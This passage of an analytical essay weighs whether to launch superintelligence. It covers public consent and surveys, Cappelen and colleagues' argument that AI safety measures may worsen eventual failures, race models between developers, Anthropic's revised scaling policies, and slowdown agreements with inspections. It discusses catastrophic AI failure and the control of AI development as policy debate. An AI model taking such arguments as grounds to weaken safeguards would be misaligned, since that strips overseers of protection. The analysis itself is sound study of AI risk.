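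The strongest objection to requiring consent for a launch is that nobody consented to the delay either. About 62 million people die each year, and some of them would gladly have accepted the risk of a launch. If the rule demands a 60 per cent majority and only 55 per cent vote to launch, the minority can block it, and some of the majority die as a result.

One reply is that launching creates a new danger, while waiting leaves people with the dangers they already faced. Like precautionary arguments in general, this supports a company's decision not to build more strongly than a government's ban on building. Another reply is that voters can reconsider a delay every year but cannot undo a fatal launch. This is a good reason to require more than a bare majority to approve a launch, but it does not help people who will die before the next vote.

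Children, who lose the most if a launch fails, cannot vote, and neither can people not yet born, who would lose everything. An electorate dominated by older people could approve a risk that suited them but was far too high for the young. A majority vote is still fairer than leaving the choice to a company, but it does not make the risk voluntary for children or for those who voted against it. For them, the right comparison would still be the stricter limits that regulators set for involuntary risks.

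### What the public says

The most detailed survey on the question is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). It polled 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", that supporters expected enormous benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks.

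Of those polled, 64 per cent thought that such AI should not be developed until someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe, including 30 per cent who thought it should never be developed. Only 16 per cent wanted development to continue through normal business processes or as fast as possible. Many of the 64 per cent must have seen the attraction, because 58 per cent of all respondents called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to build superhuman AI. Slightly more, 66 per cent, called possible human extinction a good reason not to.

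The age pattern is the reverse of what Bostrom's models would suggest. Of those who opposed development under current conditions, 45 per cent were 55 or older, while 39 per cent of its supporters were under 35. Bostrom had warned that stated preferences might not follow self-interest, since people hold different beliefs about the danger and care about their grandchildren. Greater fear of extinction does not seem to explain the older group's caution. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 62 per cent of American adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 29 per cent of those aged 65 and over. The polls asked different questions two years apart, so the comparison is only suggestive.

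The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published the 2025 survey. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the institute stresses that 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development and that 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. Both options are easy to support because the wording mentioned no downsides. Someone told that a ten-year pause might lead to a parent's death could answer differently.

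The answers also don't measure how much risk people would accept. "Safe" had no number attached, so someone who would tolerate a 1 per cent chance of extinction could choose the same answer as someone who would tolerate none. Häggström guesses that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk in exchange for a thousand-year life, but this remains untested.

Agreement in a survey may also be shallow. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to move people to act, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. People may sincerely tell a pollster that they oppose a risk of extinction and still give it little thought when they vote. That would make it hard to hold the informed election that Häggström wants.

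### Accepted and acceptable

The philosopher Behnam Taebi distinguishes the social acceptance of a risk from its ethical acceptability. Social acceptance is whether people agree to the risk, which surveys and votes can measure, while ethical acceptability is a moral judgment about whether the risk is justified, given who bears it, who benefits and what the alternatives are. The two can differ, since a town that needs jobs may accept a dangerous factory, while another may reject a well-designed nuclear waste store even though the risk is tiny and the country has no better site.

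People can therefore accept a risk that isn't acceptable, or fail to accept one that is. Close to a billion people use general-purpose AI, but using a chatbot doesn't show that someone agrees to the building of a superintelligence. Even if people voted to build one, the vote would show only that they accepted the risk, not that it was acceptable, if the developers had misled them about the danger.

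The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), the best-known public demand on this subject, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that developers would keep it safe and under control and "strong public buy-in". According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), its supporters included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The number of signatures later passed 71,000. The total indicates how widely the demand has spread, but not what share of the public supports it, because the signatories chose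 themselves.

The first condition covers part of acceptability, and the second concerns acceptance. Requiring both would stop a company from relying on an enthusiastic but badly informed public, and stop experts from deciding for everyone. But the statement does not specify how large a majority counts as strong, or whether it means the public of one country or of the world. The 2025 survey polled American adults, who make up only about 3 per cent of humanity.

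Scientific consensus would not settle the moral question either. Scientists might agree that a launch had a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone and still have no special authority to say whether that risk is low enough. If 80 per cent of the world then voted in favour, both conditions might be met, but someone would still owe the other 20 per cent an explanation of why their lives could be risked against their will.

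## Whether partial safety measures and unilateral restraint help

A company that waits for public consent or better evidence of safety cannot make its rivals wait too. If a more careless company builds superintelligence in the meantime, the first company's restraint may have made the world less safe. Some philosophers similarly worry that safety work could let developers build more powerful systems before something goes wrong, making the eventual accident worse.

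### The doomed climber

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) describes a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall but will let her climb higher first. It is kinder to refuse, because she will then break a few bones instead of dying.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

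1. A safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. People should not do something that they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that people should not make AI safer. They offer it as a puzzle, and invite anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to choose a premise to reject. They do not object to sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising them doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

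Suppose, with invented figures, that a failure this year would kill 10,000 people and that each year of delay would raise the toll by 20 per cent. If the yearly chance of a first failure is h, the expected toll of that failure is 10,000 × h/(1 − 1.2(1 − h)). That is 12,500 deaths if h is 50 per cent. A safety measure that cut h to 25 per cent would double the expected toll to 25,000, because the failure would come later on average, when it would kill more people.

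### Whether failure is inevitable

Making disasters rarer does not answer the argument, because it also delays the first one while the danger grows. Safety has to improve faster than the danger increases. Suppose the chance of failure started at 10 per cent a year and halved every year. There would be about an 81 per cent chance of never having a failure. But if the toll of a failure doubled every year, each year would still add roughly as much expected harm as the last, until a failure could kill everyone. If the toll grew by only 50 per cent a year, the expected harm added each year would fall by about a quarter annually.

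Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve this fast. Safeguards depend on fallible programmers, regulators and off-switches, which limits their reliability. Safety also requires a precision that destruction does not, and a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard to hit as the board. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched, chance fluctuations would sometimes put danger ahead.

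These are good reasons to expect that perfect safety is unattainable, but they don't show that failure will come soon. If human fallibility kept the yearly chance of failure at one in 1,000, failure would eventually be certain, but there would be an even chance of avoiding it for almost 700 years. People could use that time to look for better methods while benefiting from AI. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the benefits are speculative and that a powerful AI could do as much harm as good.

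A failure also may not lead to catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the first failure, its spread, the collapse of protective barriers and the loss of any chance to recover each need a separate explanation. Suppose a failure is certain but has a 20 per cent chance of spreading. If it spreads, the barriers have a 20 per cent chance of failing, and if they fail, there is a 10 per cent chance that recovery is impossible. The chance of an irreversible catastrophe is then 0.4 per cent, and people can reduce it further by making any of these three steps less likely.

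Cappelen and colleagues answer that such work relies on the same fallible people, and that undoing damage is harder than causing it. The work could also make the date of the first failure less predictable. Suppose the harm from a failure starts at one unit and doubles every year. A failure in year five does 32 units of harm. An even chance of failure in year two or year eight has the same average date but does 130 units on average, because a failure in year eight does 256. However, Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to the rock might greatly help the climber, since she could also grab them as she fell. Their argument is therefore strongest against measures that let developers go further without limiting the damage from a failure.

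### What an early failure changes

Refusing chalk helps the climber only if a small fall ends her climb. If she started again, she would break a few bones in the first fall and still fall to her death later. The argument against AI safety likewise works only if an early failure makes later ones less likely or less harmful.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. Saving it is plainly right because it saves 2,000 lives, even though the first successful attack then kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000. They accept this, but argue that with AI the later disasters are not certain, and that the destruction of the village might prompt the town to defend itself.

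A small effect of this kind would be enough to change the calculation. If losing the village reduced the chance of the attack on the city by half a percentage point, it would save 2,000 expected lives, as many as would be lost in the village. But nobody could be confident of an effect that small, and people might learn nothing from the first attack. Someone who would refuse to sacrifice the village even if the warning were sure to work must reject the fourth premise, a response that Cappelen and colleagues call a rather desperate way out.

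Defenders of safety measures can also argue that people may learn more from a large failure than from a small one. Cappelen and colleagues reply that, in the climbing analogy, their reasoning applies again to every later climb. They admit they have no decisive answer to someone who hopes that one serious fall would end all climbing for good, though they find the hope naive.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that developers can learn from failures that cause far fewer than 10,000 deaths, so they need not abandon safety measures to get a warning. Even if the argument is sound, it does not favour building AI without safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences, and both would stop AI from becoming more capable rather than make its development more dangerous.

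### A race with several teams

Stopping is harder when several developers are racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

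Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it also makes disaster more likely by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = μ/(en).

At that level, no team benefits from changing its choice. If μ is larger than en, every team chooses complete safety. The table shows the resulting risk of disaster when μ is 1.

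| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capabilities | Risk if every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Enmity between teams raises the risk, and adding teams does too in most versions of the model. Knowing rivals' progress is dangerous because a leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

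In this model, one team's decision to hold back can reduce the risk, although people often cite races as a reason not to hold back alone. If one of three teams with an enmity of 1 dropped out, the risk in the no-knowledge case would fall from 67 to 50 per cent, because the other two would be under less pressure. Restraint can backfire if some developers care less about safety than others, a possibility the model excludes by giving them all the same preferences.

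### A careful developer and a careless one

Suppose a careful developer would build a superintelligence with a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe and a careless one would build it with a 20 per cent risk. Each is equally likely to finish first, and whoever does prevents the other from deploying. The total risk is then 12.5 per cent. If the careful developer withdraws, the careless one builds alone and the risk rises to 20 per cent. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

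| Assumption | Careful developer competes | Careful developer withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winner deploys | 12.5% | 20% |
| Both deploy, with independent risks | 24% | 20% |
| Competition makes both hurry, raising their risks to 12% and 30% | 21% | 20% |
| Withdrawal creates an even chance of an agreement to wait until the risk is 2% | 12.5% | 11% |

In the last row, withdrawal reduces the risk only if it makes an agreement more than about 42 per cent likely, which is a lot to expect from one company's example. The required probability is lower for a company that is behind. If the careful developer had only a 20 per cent chance of finishing first, the risk with both competing would be 17 per cent, and a 17 per cent chance of an agreement would be enough to justify withdrawing. But rivals might take less notice if a trailing company withdrew.

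A developer that competes to keep a careless rival from winning has to show three things, all of which it has a financial interest in believing: that it is more careful than the rival, that its participation doesn't speed up the race, and that stopping would not persuade others to stop.

### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic said in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) that it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Many people took this as an unconditional pledge to pause if necessary. But Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), point out that the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection.

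Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pledge. The company now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety that Anthropic can't yet match. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

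Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, explains his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Protecting a model's weights from the best-resourced governments might require a pause of years. The old policy would have required a pause once a model crossed certain thresholds, which put staff under great pressure to conclude that it had not. He wanted to remove that pressure, though he does not think staff made unreasonable decisions.

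Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would alarm anyone. There is a wide "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot show that it is high. Anthropic tightened its safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that pausing then would look like a false alarm, though he accepts that a lone pause could someday be the best way to warn people.

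Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise Anthropic would probably not have kept. They still worry that the company is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks and that others will weaken their policies in response. They add that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

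Anthropic's history is some evidence that restraint spreads. According to Anthropic's announcement of its revised safety policy (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, and some companies built similar filters to block help with biological weapons. These measures reduced risk without requiring anyone to stop development. They are weaker evidence that competitors would copy a pause of several years, which would be far more expensive.

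### Calls for a joint slowdown

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter to the US government. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they wanted the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate pause.

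OpenAI endorsed the aim, saying that the world may at some point need to slow the most advanced development, in a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said much the same after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In September, Amodei published his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do without falling behind. Altman promised to match that commitment.

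### A binding agreement

Axios compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where all would prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each does better by racing whatever the others do. A binding agreement could solve this by punishing anyone who raced. Karnofsky rejects the comparison because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. But players in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same, so this is an argument against pausing alone. His objection would apply to an agreement only if those companies preferred a race even to a joint slowdown, perhaps because they thought the danger was small. Governments would then have to force them to take part.

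A promise to slow down if competitors do is not enough. If two companies each wait for evidence that the other has become safer, both can keep their promises and go on racing. A regulator could make them slow down together. Anthropic says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to judge every leading developer's safety arguments and for countries to adopt similar standards.

Even an unreliable agreement could be worthwhile. In the example of the two developers, suppose both agree to wait until the risk is 2 per cent, but there is some chance that the careless one secretly breaks the agreement and builds at a 20 per cent risk. The agreement is still safer than the race, which carries a 12.5 per cent risk, unless the chance of cheating is above about 58 per cent.

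Inspectors would have to catch a company breaking the agreement before it finished training, since a fine would mean little to a company that already controlled a superintelligence. If they had a 30 per cent chance each month of discovering a secret training run, they would catch 88 per cent of runs that took six months but only 51 per cent of runs that took two. More efficient training would therefore make the agreement harder to enforce. Inspections could also reveal how close the competitors were, and in the race model this knowledge makes them cut safety further if the agreement collapses. Armstrong and colleagues note, however, that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

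An agreement that left out some countries or exempted military projects could move the work to less careful developers, a risk Bostrom warns of with badly designed pauses. Its members would also have to agree on when to slow down, and in the grey zone they could easily disagree. Mowshowitz argues that they must prepare before they need to act. If inspections took two years to set up and AI could become dangerous within one, governments would have to start while experts still disagreed about the danger.
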